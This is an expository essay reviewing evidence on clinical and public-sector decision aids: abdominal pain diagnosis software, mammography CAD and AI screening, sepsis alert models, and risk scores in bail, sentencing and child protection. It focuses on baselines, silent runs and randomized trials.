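Sudden abdominal pain may mean appendicitis, which needs an operation, but about half of the patients who reach a British hospital with it have no identifiable cause. In 1971, a surgical team at the General Infirmary in Leeds tested a program on 304 such patients. Doctors recorded each patient's symptoms and signs, and the program compared them with records of earlier patients to work out the probability of each of seven diagnoses. Its first choice matched the final diagnosis in 91.8% of cases, compared with 79.6% for the most senior clinician to see each patient.

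The team scored the clinicians and the program on the same patients and kept the program's output from the clinicians, so this was effectively a silent trial. Hasman, in the 1999 commentary *Computer-Aided Diagnosis of Abdominal Pain*, rightly praises how thorough the study was. Few aids on sale today come with as much evidence about how clinicians perform unaided. But the evidence came from one surgical unit, and it could not show what doctors would do with the program's advice.

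Adams, Chan and colleagues (1986), in *Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain*, tested the program in eight hospitals and followed 16,737 patients. Seven of the hospitals first recorded how their doctors did without it. At baseline, the first doctor to see a patient made the diagnosis later recorded at discharge in 45.6% of cases, compared with 65.3% with the program in place. The share of inflamed appendixes that had burst before surgery fell from 23.7% to 11.5%. Deaths fell from 1.20% to 0.92% of patients, a change that chance could explain.

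The 20-percentage-point gain in those figures cannot be credited to the computer alone, because it was introduced with a paper form listing what to ask and examine, and some doctors also received feedback on their own results. To separate these effects, four of the hospitals divided 112 doctors into groups. All the groups used the form, and some also had the computer, the feedback or both. Accuracy rose from 45.7% to 56.7% with the form alone and to 64.8% with the form and the computer, so the form accounted for more than half of the improvement.

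One reason is that the form required a diagnosis. In the baseline period, the first doctor recorded no diagnosis in 14% of cases, and the researchers counted each blank as an error. In the test period, 2% were blank.

Accuracy was also a poor measure of care. At the three largest sites, 63% of baseline patients had pain with no identifiable cause. A doctor who gave every patient that diagnosis would have been right nearly as often as doctors using the program, but would have sent home every patient with appendicitis. The data on burst appendixes and the rate of serious errors, which fell from 6.3% to 2.7%, are better evidence that care improved.

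### The form and the program in separate groups

The 1986 study compared its groups with an earlier period and had no concurrent group of doctors working without an aid. Liu, Wyatt and colleagues (2006), in *Systematic reviews of clinical decision tools for acute abdominal pain*, add that the eight hospitals followed different protocols, so their results should not have been pooled as one study. They found only one randomized trial of the program's effect on care, by Wellwood and colleagues (1992), which allocated 40 doctors to four groups.

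| What the doctors had | Patients | Appendicitis cases recognized at first diagnosis | Patients admitted | Operations that found nothing needing surgery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No aid | 1,610 | 29 of 102 (28%) | 42.8% | 1.9% |
| Form | 1,598 | 39 of 92 (42%) | 38.2% | 1.5% |
| Form and program | 986 | 35 of 73 (48%) | 38.5% | 1.2% |
| Form, program and monthly feedback | 999 | 26 of 57 (46%) | 34.2% | 1.2% |

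Doctors with the form admitted fewer patients than doctors without it, and adding the program made no further difference. The program's gain in recognizing appendicitis, from 42% to 48%, has a margin of error of about 15 points either way. Even the larger gap between no aid and the three aided groups is borderline, since Liu and colleagues give its p-value as 0.035 in one place and 0.07 in another. Burst appendixes were too rare to show whether the program affected how often they happened. *Systematic review of the effects of care*, which covers several scoring rules for appendicitis, estimates that they were 0.81 times as frequent with the program as with a form alone (95% interval 0.31 to 2.16).

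The program's apparent benefit thus depended on the comparison. It seemed to add 20 points over a baseline, but compared with doctors who used the form in the same months, it added about 8 points in 1986 and no gain the trial could distinguish from chance in 1992. The 1992 result reflects how doctors actually used the program, which was in half of the eligible cases, and they had its output before making a diagnosis in only 39%. The program might have helped more if doctors had consulted it every time, but a hospital could not have ensured that by buying it.

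The emergency department could repeat the 1986 mistake in its live trial if the aid's supplier also redesigned the triage form, because the department would credit the software with any improvement the form produced. Adding a third group of patients, seen by nurses using the new form without alerts, would let the department measure the two effects separately.

### Scotland, and what became of the program

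*How Accurate is Computer-Aided Diagnosis?* (Sutton, 1989) tested a diagnostic program on 6,962 cases of abdominal pain at three Scottish hospitals. The program was right in 48% to 59% of cases and an amended version in 56% to 62%, while clinicians were right in a steady 65%. Sutton concluded that such systems had no useful role in diagnosing abdominal pain.

Diagnostic tools for abdominal pain tend to look better where they were developed, which explains part of the fall from 91.8%. Liu and colleagues compared studies of many such tools by the diagnostic odds ratio, which is the odds of a positive result among sick patients divided by the odds among healthy ones. The ratio was about eight times higher when researchers tested a tool at its home site than at an independent one, and three times higher when developers did the testing. The Leeds program also depended on doctors using words such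 as "tenderness" in the same way, and Hasman notes that doctors in different places did not.

The Scottish hospitals needed their own baseline to reach the right conclusion. If they had used the English figure of 45.6%, the program would have seemed to outperform their doctors everywhere. The English baseline came from the first doctor to see each patient, who was often very junior, so a hospital where more experienced staff saw patients first would have had less to gain from the program.

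Few hospitals kept the program. Clyma and Lancaster (1993) report in *Computer aided diagnosis of abdominal pain* that seven health districts in northwest England introduced it on trial in 1987, and only two still used it routinely a year later. The people they interviewed blamed lack of support from consultants, the attitude of junior doctors, and too few clerical staff. At one of the 1986 hospitals, use fell from 64% of cases to 10%. Hasman thinks five minutes per patient was too long for a doctor who saw 15 to 20 patients a day.

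By then Sutton had also reviewed the earlier research in *Computer-Aided Diagnosis* (1989), which attributes much of the improvement to structured forms and some to feedback, and recommends that researchers work on those. Seventeen years later, Liu and colleagues estimated that a paper checklist was 100 to 900 times more cost-effective than the computer, although they based this on the single randomized trial. A silent run at each new hospital would have revealed the fall in accuracy in the 1970s. A trial with a forms-only group would have shown that the forms, the cheapest part of the package, produced most of the improvement.

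### Computer-aided detection and American mammography

About five in every 1,000 women screened by mammography have breast cancer, and radiologists miss some of these cancers. Computer-aided detection (CAD) was meant to catch the ones they miss. The radiologist reads the images first, then looks at the areas the software has marked as suspicious, and decides whether to recall the woman for more tests. The FDA approved the first system in 1998.

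Unlike most decision aids, computer-aided detection (CAD) came with an estimate of how often radiologists missed cancers without it. Warren Burhenne, Wood and colleagues (2000), in *Potential Contribution of Computer-Aided Detection to the Sensitivity of Screening Mammography*, reviewed the previous mammograms of women whose cancer was later found by screening. In 115 of 427 cases, a panel of radiologists judged that the earlier images had already justified a recall, which implied that radiologists were missing about 21% of detectable cancers. The software marked the cancer in 77% of those 115 cases.

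This figure was for the aid alone. The software of the time put about two false marks on a normal set of images. If a radiologist misses one cancer per 1,000 women, the software makes about 2,000 false marks for each mark that could catch a missed cancer. A radiologist who has dismissed 2,000 false marks in a row may well dismiss the correct one too.

American insurers paid for CAD before anyone had settled the question. Medicare, the federal program for older Americans, increased its payment in 2002, and by 2008 radiologists were using CAD on about three-quarters of Medicare screening mammograms.

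Fenton, Taplin and colleagues (2007) then measured screening with computer-aided detection (CAD) in *Influence of Computer-Aided Detection on Performance of Screening Mammography*, using 429,345 mammograms from 43 facilities between 1998 and 2002. Seven of the facilities adopted CAD during that time. At those seven, sensitivity rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, a change that could be due to chance. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom radiologists correctly do not recall, fell from 90.2% to 87.2%. Biopsies rose by about 20%, but cancers found barely changed, from 4.15 to 4.20 per 1,000 mammograms.

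Taken at face value, those figures mean about 30 extra false alarms and 0.05 extra cancers found per 1,000 women, or about 600 false alarms for each additional cancer. The true ratio could be much better or worse, because the increase in cancers found is too small to distinguish from zero. The study also covered only seven facilities, and their radiologists were still learning the system.

Lehman, Wellman and colleagues (2015) answered the second objection in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*. They studied 2003 to 2009, when CAD was well established and the images were digital. Sensitivity was 85.3% on about 496,000 mammograms read with CAD and 87.3% on about 130,000 read without it. Specificity was nearly identical, and both groups had 4.1 cancers detected per 1,000 mammograms. Facilities with CAD may have differed from those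 without it, so the most informative comparison covers the 107 radiologists who read mammograms both with and without CAD. They were less sensitive with CAD (odds ratio 0.53, 95% interval 0.29 to 0.97), possibly because they assumed that an image CAD had not marked was normal.

CAD had more favorable results in England, where the screening program has two people read each mammogram. *Single Reading with Computer-Aided Detection for Screening Mammography* (Gilbert, Astley and colleagues, 2008) compared two readers with one reader using CAD, and most of the 31,057 women had their mammograms read both ways. Two readers found 87.7% of the cancers and one reader with CAD found 87.2%, with a slightly higher recall rate (3.9% against 3.4%). A service that is short of radiologists might accept that trade. An American clinic with one reader per image was buying CAD to improve that reader's performance,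 and evidence that it did so was missing.

A silent trial of CAD would have correctly confirmed that the software marked many of the cancers radiologists missed. Only a live test could show that the marks did not lead radiologists to find more cancers. A randomized trial at a few dozen facilities around 2000 could have shown this before Medicare raised its payment.

### AI reading against a measured standard

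European screening programs were in a stronger position when they began testing newer AI, because they already tracked what their readers missed. They count interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal mammogram and before the next screening. The corresponding row in the emergency department's table is blank. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that German screening with two readers detected 70% to 72% of cancers between 2011 and 2016.

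The measured baseline for human readers' sensitivity depends on how long researchers follow the women screened. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, a study of Google's system in the National Health Service, reports a sensitivity of 43.7% for the first human reader. That figure is for one reader rather than two, and the researchers followed women for 39 months, so more cancers had time to appear and count as misses. On the same mammograms, the AI alone had a higher sensitivity, 54.1%, and a slightly lower specificity, 94.3% against the first reader's 95.2%.

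The largest test of AI in live mammogram reading is MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to reading with AI. The software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues report the main result in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (2026).

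The researchers tested whether AI-supported reading was no worse than double reading, and decided in advance to accept an increase in interval cancers of no more than 20%. Mammography screening has reduced deaths from breast cancer in many countries, so they had good evidence that the existing process works, which the emergency department did not have.

| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
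|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The interval cancer rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it, and the upper limit of the 95% interval (0.65 to 1.18) was only just within the non-inferiority margin. This does not establish that AI reduced interval cancers, so the phrase "fewer missed cancer cases" in the headline of Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* overstates the result. With AI, radiologists also had 44% less reading to do and found 29% more cancers at screening. Specificity was the same in both groups, so there is no need to decide how many extra false alarms the additional detections would justify.

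Each sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. The sensitivities imply that radiologists found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without. Adding the interval cancers gives 420 known cancers in the AI group and 355 in the other. Random assignment should have put about the same number in each group, and a gap of 65 is more than chance would usually produce.

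Some of the extra cancers found with AI must therefore correspond to cancers in the other group that had not yet been detected. If all of them did, double reading would have found 262 of about 420 cancers, a sensitivity of 62% instead of 74%, and the benefit of AI would be larger than the published figures suggest. But some may be cancers that would never have harmed the woman. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a 2026 position paper, argues that the benefit is probably real, because most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. The women's next screening round would help to settle this, since it should find the cancers whose detection double reading had only delayed.

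MASAI tested a combination of changes, as the Leeds researchers did. AI decided how many people read each mammogram and also marked suspicious areas. No group in the trial used AI for only one of these, so a screening program could not tell from the trial whether the marks were worth having. The result also does not transfer directly to the United States, where the existing process is different because one radiologist usually reads each mammogram.

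Performance also depends on the software version. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares the version that MASAI used with a newer one on Norwegian mammograms. The newer version gave its highest score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%, but to no more of the interval cancers (about 45% with either version). A program that installed the newer version would have two people read more of the cancers that radiologists tend to find anyway, but no more of the harder ones.

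Several Swedish regions have begun using AI in screening. Regions that adopt it later still have reason to first run the software without letting it affect care. When the NHS researchers did this with Google's system on 9,266 live cases at 12 sites, its scores differed from those on the stored images, and the threshold for flagging a woman had to change.

### Sepsis alerts and the patients already under treatment

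Sepsis can kill within hours, and doctors treat it with antibiotics and fluids, so an early warning could save lives. Epic, which supplies electronic health records to many American hospitals, built a model that repeatedly scores each inpatient's risk of sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic's own documents gave the model an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83, but did not show how often hospital staff would have recognized sepsis in time without it.

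Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) made that comparison in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*. They examined 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's medical center, of which 2,552 involved sepsis. Epic's model had an AUC of 0.63. At a threshold within Epic's recommended range, it flagged 6,971 stays (18%), including 843 of the 2,552 that involved sepsis (33%).

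Clinicians had already given 660 of those 843 patients antibiotics in time, so the model identified only 183 patients, 7% of those with sepsis, whom they had not treated promptly. Staff would have had to respond to about 38 flagged patients to reach each of the 183, and 33 of the 38 would not have had sepsis. A hospital might accept that many false alarms for a disease this dangerous, but it would have to base the decision on the 183 cases that clinicians had not treated promptly.

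The figure of 183 is also a best case, because clinicians would have had to act on every alert to reach it. But prompt antibiotics are only one sign that a doctor has recognized sepsis, and an alert might improve other parts of a patient's treatment.

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) looked at the timing more directly in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, which covered 77,582 stays at the same medical center. The model's AUC was 0.62 on scores from before a patient met the formal criteria for sepsis. But doctors often suspect sepsis earlier than that and order blood cultures, fluids or antibiotics. When the researchers removed every score that came after such a step, the AUC fell to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing.

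The model had apparently been detecting the doctors' own suspicion, which appears in the record as orders and test results. Removing those scores leaves the hardest patients, so any model would do worse, but they are also the only patients for whom an alert would tell a doctor something new. Both studies come from one medical center and cover the first version of the model. Epic released a revised version in 2022 and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients. These results don't show how well that version works.

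Hospitals could have found this out before switching the alerts on. A review of past sepsis cases would have shown how many patients received antibiotics late, and therefore the most an alert could achieve. Running the model with its alerts hidden from staff would then have shown how many such patients it flagged before staff acted. Neither step requires the developer's cooperation or access to the model's code.

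### Sepsis systems with outcome data

Researchers have measured patient outcomes for other systems. TREWS, developed at Johns Hopkins University, monitored 590,736 patients at five hospitals in a study by Adams, Henry and colleagues (2022), *Prospective, multi-site study of patient outcomes after implementation of the TREWS machine learning-based early warning system for sepsis*. It flagged 6,877 patients with sepsis before they had received antibiotics. Among these patients, those whose doctor or nurse confirmed the alert within three hours had an in-hospital death rate 3.3 percentage points lower than the rest, after adjustment.

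Every patient in the study had an alert, so that comparison measures the effect of responding quickly, not the effect of having the system. Patients without alerts would have been the right comparison. Staff may also respond faster when a ward is quiet or the illness is obvious, and the adjustment can account only for differences that appear in the records.

*Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care and survival* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) compared care before and after the launch of COMPOSER, a system at the University of California San Diego, with unaided care as the baseline. The study covered 6,217 patients with sepsis in two emergency departments. After the launch, the hospital death rate was 1.9 percentage points lower than expected from the earlier trend, a relative fall of 17%. The rate at which staff completed the recommended set of sepsis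 treatments was also 5 percentage points higher. The researchers modeled the trend carefully, but most of their baseline period fell during the COVID-19 pandemic, and the period after launch lasted only about five months.

Even Epic's model has done better in a randomized test than its AUC would suggest. At a Cleveland hospital, Tarabichi, Cheng and colleagues (2022) ran the model on emergency patients and randomly chose which flagged patients' alerts to show. Each alert shown put a flag in the patient's record and notified a pharmacist. Among 598 patients, the median time to antibiotics was 2.3 hours with the alert and 3.0 hours without it. Patients in the alert group also spent more days alive and out of the hospital over the next four weeks (24.1 against 22.5). The trial was too small to measure deaths reliably, and it had no group with the pharmacist but not the model, so it is unclear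 whether the model or the pharmacist sped up treatment.

The best evidence on deaths comes from a trial of a much simpler aid. *Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards* (Arabi, Alsaawi and colleagues, 2024) tested an alert that fires when a patient meets two of three criteria: fast breathing, low blood pressure and an altered mental state. Forty-five wards in five Saudi hospitals switched it on in random order, and the trial covered 60,055 patients. The risk of dying in the hospital within 90 days was 15% lower with the alert (95% interval 7% to 23%). Some other outcomes were worse, including more emergency resuscitation calls and more *C. difficile* infections, which antibiotics can trigger.

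A hospital choosing a sepsis alert in 2026 therefore has strong randomized evidence for a rule that a nurse could apply by hand. The evidence for TREWS and COMPOSER comes from comparisons in which something other than the alert might explain the results. Machine learning may still improve on the simple rule, since a model can use far more information than three vital signs. A trial could test this by giving some wards the rule and others the model, as Wellwood and colleagues did with the paper form and the Leeds program.

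## Risk scores in bail courts and child protection

Courts and child protection agencies have a worse form of the selective labels problem than hospitals, which usually find out eventually whether a patient was ill. American courts and agencies have adopted risk scores anyway, often because a study showed that the score could predict an outcome. These studies do not measure how well judges and caseworkers decide without the score, or what they will do once they have it.

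### What a validated score leaves out

Almost all the scores that American courts use are checklists (Stevenson and Doleac 2019, *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*). An official adds up points for facts such as age, past convictions and missed court dates, and the total puts the defendant in a risk group. Researchers validate a checklist by following past defendants and confirming that those with higher totals reoffended or missed court more often. *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes* (Sloan, Naufal and Caspers 2018) reported that most research on these tools was of this kind, and that very little examined what happened after a court adopted one. One reason it gave is that most places do not keep records that follow a defendant from arrest to the end of the case and note whether anyone calculated a score.

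A score can pass this test and still give a judge no new information. Suppose 10% of low-risk defendants miss court and 30% of high-risk defendants do, so the score is valid. If judges already release nearly everyone in the low-risk group and few people in the high-risk group, because they read the same criminal records, the score will change little. If they release both groups at the same rate, using the score could prevent many missed hearings. The validation study could look the same in both courts. To find out which case applies, a court has to score its past defendants and count how many in each group its judges released.

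### Kentucky's judges return to old habits

In 2011, Kentucky made a risk score compulsory in bail decisions statewide. Megan Stevenson, a law professor, compared decisions before and after the change in a study published in 2018. The Intercept (2020) reports that the share of defendants released without posting bail rose by 13 percentage points in the first months, and that the effect was greater for people the tool rated low or moderate risk. By the beginning of 2016, less than half of the gain remained. Stevenson told the outlet that judges were going back to their earlier ways, and the research director of a Kentucky policy center said that they were overriding the tool.

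Missed court dates and pretrial crime also rose, according to Sloan and colleagues' summary of the study. Releasing more defendants by any method tends to increase both, so the rise does not show that the score picked the wrong people. Testing that would require comparing it with the rise that would have occurred if the same judges had released just as many more people on their own judgment, which a before-and-after study cannot measure.

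Such a study may also attribute to the score the effects of other changes made around the same time. Those changes don't explain as easily why the effect faded, because the state still required a score while judges' decisions drifted back.

### Virginia's empty checkbox

In the 1990s Virginia's legislature lengthened sentences for violent crime and, to free prison beds, set a goal of keeping 25% of nonviolent offenders out of jail or prison. To help meet that goal, the state's sentencing commission studied 1,500 nonviolent offenders to see who was convicted of another felony within three years, and built a scored checklist from the results. If a defendant convicted of a drug, larceny or fraud offense scored below a cut-off, a ticked box on the judge's cover sheet recommended an alternative punishment. Judges could ignore the recommendation. The checklist went into use statewide in July 2002.

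Stevenson and Doleac first compared defendants who scored just below the cut-off with those who scored just above it. The two groups were almost identical, apart from whether the recommendation box was ticked. Defendants whose box was ticked were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter, so the recommendation influenced sentencing.

They then tested whether the tool had achieved its purpose by comparing defendants who were eligible for a score with those who weren't, before and after the launch. Neither the incarceration rate nor the average sentence changed for eligible defendants. Sentences fell by about 7% for the fifth of defendants with the lowest predicted scores and rose by about 10% for the fifth with the highest, apparently because judges treated an empty box as a reason for a harsher sentence.

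The tool could have reduced crime by changing who was incarcerated, even without reducing the number of people incarcerated, but Stevenson and Doleac found in their 2019 working paper that new felony convictions rose by about one percentage point. In the version published in 2024, they conclude that the tool led to no detectable improvement in public safety or reduction in incarceration.

Judges followed 44% of the recommendations for diversion, but that figure doesn't show whether the tool influenced them. If judges had already been diverting 44% of similar defendants, the tool would not have changed the diversion rate for that group. Nobody can look up the earlier rate, because the state has no scores for defendants sentenced before the launch and did not keep all the information needed to calculate them. Stevenson and Doleac had to estimate those scores from age, offense and criminal history.

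Judges tended to depart from the tool's recommendations by continuing to spare young defendants it rated high risk. Being under 30 added 13 points to a defendant's score, more than the nine points for five or more previous terms behind bars. Courts, however, have long treated youth as a reason for leniency, because they see young people as less to blame for what they do. After the launch, defendants under 23 became 4 percentage points more likely to be incarcerated, relative to older ones. If judges had followed every recommendation, the increase would have been 15 percentage points.

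A judge who is lenient with a 20-year-old who has a high risk score may know that the risk is high. Stevenson and Doleac therefore suspect that earlier research, including the New York study that estimated large gains from using an algorithm in bail decisions, overstated how often judges predict badly. The commission could have seen this conflict before 2002 by scoring past offenders and checking which groups its judges had treated more leniently than their scores implied.

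Virginia's separate tool for sex offenders, introduced in 2001, could only lengthen the recommended sentence. Yet after its launch, people convicted of rape became 5 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated, and their sentences fell by about 24%. Several judges told the researchers that a low score protected them if someone they had treated leniently reoffended. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not test it. The number of cases was also small, since sex offenses made up about 3% of felony convictions.

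*Judging Risk*, a study of Virginia's courts and judges' opinions, found that judges also differed greatly in how they used the scores and were divided in their attitudes, even though others had called the state's tool a national model. About 30% of apparently eligible defendants had no score. Stevenson and Doleac found no change in racial disparities statewide, although they could not rule out a 12% relative increase in sentence length for Black defendants. Disparities grew in the courts where the ticked box had the most effect.

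Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* (2024) describes another study of more than 50,000 Virginia convictions. Its headline is easy to misread because it mentions only low-risk offenders. Stevenson and Doleac also found that low-risk offenders spent less time in jail, but that higher-risk offenders spent more. An evaluation restricted to the people a tool is supposed to help would miss that increase.

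### Two months in Travis County

On January 14, 2013, Travis County, Texas, which had used no risk score, began scoring more than three-quarters of the people booked into its jail. The tool came from Ohio, and researchers at the University of Cincinnati had validated it. It uses six facts, including age, past failures to appear, employment and drug abuse. A county pretrial officer turned the score into a recommendation, and the judge could release the defendant without payment, set a cash amount or refuse release.

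Sloan and colleagues (2025) compared people booked just before the change with people booked just after it. The county had not announced the date, so nobody could have timed an arrest to get a score or avoid one. In the published version of the study, release on a nonfinancial bond rose by 6.5% and pretrial detention fell by 8.5%. These are relative changes, so if 50 of every 100 defendants had been getting such a bond, about 53 would get one afterward. Violent crime by released defendants did not increase, and there was weaker evidence of a rise in nonviolent crime.

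Neither change in judges' decisions lasted more than two months. Judges most likely went back to deciding as they had before, as in Kentucky, but the study's design cannot confirm this. Its evidence is strongest for the days around the launch, because other things could have changed over longer periods. Judges' goodwill was evidently not enough to sustain the effect. In a Texas survey that the working paper cites, 70% of judges supported adopting pretrial scores or did not oppose it.

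The 2018 working paper did not report the fade and suggested that counties could use scores to reduce the cost of detention, advice that an eight-week pilot would also have supported.

The county also became known for the tool. Texas Appleseed (2019), an advocacy group, told legislators that Travis County had adopted a validated risk assessment and released many low-risk people on personal bond, while Dallas, El Paso and Tarrant counties released only about 3% to 6% of defendants that way. But Travis County was already known as one of the first in Texas to try to reduce pretrial detention. The tool's 6.5% effect, which faded within two months, could not account for a gap that large, and the comparison mainly reflects the counties' different policies.

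### Judges who agree with the score

Most places that adopt a bail score let judges ignore it, so one could argue that the tools would work if judges followed them. The research institute RAND examined this in *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment* (Anwar, Engberg and colleagues, 2024). Where the score recommended release, 15% of judges followed it less than 40% of the time, and 22% followed it more than 70% of the time. Judges who departed from it often gave more weight than the tool did to a defendant's record and the seriousness of the charge. Half of the variation between judges could not be explained by any characteristic the researchers could observe, such as age or previous occupation.

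Judges who usually followed the tool's recommendations released more than three times as many defendants as judges who seldom did, but defendants who came before either group reoffended at the same rate. Racial disparities in detention were smaller among judges who followed the recommendations more often. Anwar and colleagues conclude that the stricter judges could release more people without affecting public safety by following the tool more often.

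That conclusion may be right, but it is more about leniency than about the score. Suppose a tool recommends release for 70 of every 100 defendants. A judge who releases 90 without looking at the tool will still match at least 60 of the 70 recommendations, while a strict judge who also ignores it will appear to reject most of them. If the two judges see similar defendants, comparing them shows what happens when a court releases more people. As with the emergency department's stricter nurses, a court could get the same result without a score by asking its strict judges to be more lenient.

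Angelova and colleagues tested the quality of overrides more directly. In the bail courts they studied, 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most did no better than if they had chosen at random. This is the strongest evidence that judges' discretion often adds nothing to the prediction of misconduct. But judges may have had aims other than predicting misconduct, as Virginia's judges clearly did.

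### What the Allegheny tool predicts

Child protection agencies in the United States decide each year how to respond to about four million reports of suspected abuse or neglect. Staff have to choose within minutes which families to visit, using what the caller said and whatever the agency already knows. In August 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, began giving its hotline staff a score from the Allegheny Family Screening Tool to help them choose. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, by Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, describes how the tool works.

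The county developed the tool from its records of reports received between April 2010 and July 2014. One model estimates the probability that the agency will remove a child from the home, and another estimates the probability that the child will be reported again. Both use child welfare, public benefits, criminal justice and behavioral health records for everyone connected with the report. The software converts each probability to a score from 1 to 20 and shows the worker the highest score that any child received from either model. If a child's removal score is 18 or more, the worker needs a supervisor's approval to close the report without an investigation, which the agency calls screening it out.

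Neither model predicts abuse, because the records include only abuse that someone discovered. The selective labels problem also arises here, because a child can be removed only after an investigation. When staff screen out a report, the records show no removal whether the home was safe or dangerous, unless a later report brings the agency back.

Because removal is the agency's own action, the tool also partly learns how the agency has behaved. Suppose two neighborhoods each have 1,000 reported children, 100 of whom are in danger. Staff investigate 60% of the reports in one neighborhood and 30% in the other, and they remove half of the endangered children they find. The records will show 30 removals in the first neighborhood and 15 in the second. A model that picks up on features of the neighborhoods, such as how many families receive public benefits, will rate children in the first as twice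 as likely to be removed. That forecast is correct, but it is a misleading guide to danger because children in both neighborhoods are equally likely to be in danger.

The approval rule could reinforce the pattern. If it leads staff to investigate more families with high scores, they will find grounds to remove more of those children, and the county's next data will make the score look more accurate. Predicting whether a family will be reported again avoids part of the problem, since anyone can call the hotline about a family the agency never visited, but that prediction still depends on who gets reported. In one county, three-quarters of reports came from people legally required to make them, such as teachers, police officers and doctors, and families who have more contact with them are more likely to be reported.

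Developers know this and choose removal as the proxy because the alternatives seem worse. Grimon and Mills (2025), who tested a similar tool in *Better Together?*, explain that foster care placement involves discretion but is one of the firmer signs of serious concern in an agency's own records. That is a fair defense of the choice, but only information from outside the agency can show how well removal tracks actual harm.

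### When the Allegheny tool showed wrong scores

After launch, Allegheny County discovered that its tool had shown wrong scores for some reports because live database queries sometimes returned zero for families that had a history. The county disclosed the fault, and researchers used it to test whether staff were simply following the displayed scores.

De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova reported their first results in 2020, and the longer paper by Fogliato and colleagues repeats the analysis with stronger methods. After the launch, workers' decisions moved closer to the tool's recommendations, so they were paying attention to it. But they were less likely to follow a wrong score than a correct one, and they did not screen out a report just because the displayed score was wrongly low. However, they deferred slightly too much when screening out a report required a supervisor's approval.

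Staff could make these corrections because they had the caller's account and could look at the family's records. A tool that showed them the score but not the records would have removed that protection. The errors were often mild, though, so the episode is weaker evidence of how staff would handle a seriously misleading tool.

The researchers call a score wrong if it differs from a later recalculation, not if it misjudged the child's danger. Part of the difference came from information that changed as a case developed, such as who the suspected perpetrator was, and that was not available to any tool when the call came in. A worker who departed from the displayed score toward the recalculated one came closer to the score the tool gave with better information. Whether that worker was right about the family is unknown, and so is the accuracy of the county's decisions before 2016.

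The study also found that launching the tool did not significantly widen or narrow racial and socioeconomic disparities. Treating the scores alone as decisions would have produced much larger disparities than staff did when using them. Grimon and Mills cite two other evaluations that compared periods with and without a tool, by Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2019) and Rittenhouse and colleagues (2024), and both found that racial disparities in the agency's interventions fell. Other changes in the county over the same years could have affected the results of all these studies. None gives much evidence that the tool made disparities in staff decisions worse, and Fogliato and colleagues' result is a strong reason not to let it decide alone.

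### Randomized trials with outcomes from outside the agency

Grimon and Mills's trial avoids most of these problems. In a Colorado county, teams of about five social workers meet each weekday morning to decide which reported families to investigate. For a random selection of families, the teams could also consult a score from 1 to 20 that predicted removal to foster care within two years. The trial covered 4,681 cases. The teams did not have to consult the score, but they did so in at least 73% of the decisions where it was available.

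The main results came from the state's hospital records, which exist whether or not the agency investigated a child, so they can show harm in families the teams did not investigate. Children whose teams had the tool had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries than those whose teams did not, and the teams investigated about the same proportion of families in both groups. An earlier version of the paper put the reduction at 29%. Much of the benefit was in keeping children out of the worst-off 1%, so the estimate depends on a small number of seriously harmed children and is probably less precise than a single percentage suggests. Some injuries that send children to the hospital are not due to maltreatment, but random allocation should have spread accidents evenly between the groups.

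The teams did not get these results by following the score, since they investigated no more of the high-scoring children than teams without the tool did. Notes of their discussions suggest that the tool saved them from searching through a family's history, so they could focus more on what had changed in the home. The researchers estimate that teams with the tool did better than the tool would have done alone, but this comparison relies on bounds and modeling because the tool did not decide alone in any group.

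The trial also gave the county its first measurement of how its teams decided without the tool. Unaided teams investigated Black children far more often than other children with similar risk factors. Teams with the tool investigated fewer low-scoring Black children, with no distinguishable increase in harm. This result is tentative because only 4% of children in the trial were Black. The tool also appeared to halve disparities in harm between groups of children, but this effect was not statistically significant.

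The trial has two limitations. Its teams discussed every family, whereas in Allegheny a call worker decides, sometimes with a supervisor. This difference matters because the improvements in equity were greater when larger teams used the tool. The trial was also part of a research program led partly by the tool's developer, Rhema Vaithianathan, though the researchers registered it in advance.

*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, by Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, reports a second randomized trial, which covered 4,752 referrals over 14 months in Northampton County. Supervisors who saw a score ordered more foster care placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk, with little change for the others. There were fewer later reports of maltreatment, and no evidence that racial gaps widened.

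The drop in reports is harder to interpret than the drop in hospital admissions in Colorado. A child in foster care no longer lives in the home that people were reporting, so the placements alone may explain some of the drop, and it doesn't show whether they were justified. Together, the two trials show that a score can change decisions in very different ways, since the Colorado teams used theirs without acting more often on high-scoring children.

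### What defenders and critics can claim

Defenders of risk scores say the tools exposed inconsistent decisions that nobody had examined. The evidence of inconsistency is good. RAND found that judges varied widely in how often they followed release recommendations, and Angelova and colleagues found that most overrides were no better than chance. In child protection, Grimon and Mills calculate from California data for 2014 to 2019 that most children confirmed as victims of maltreatment for the first time had been the subject of an earlier report that nobody investigated.

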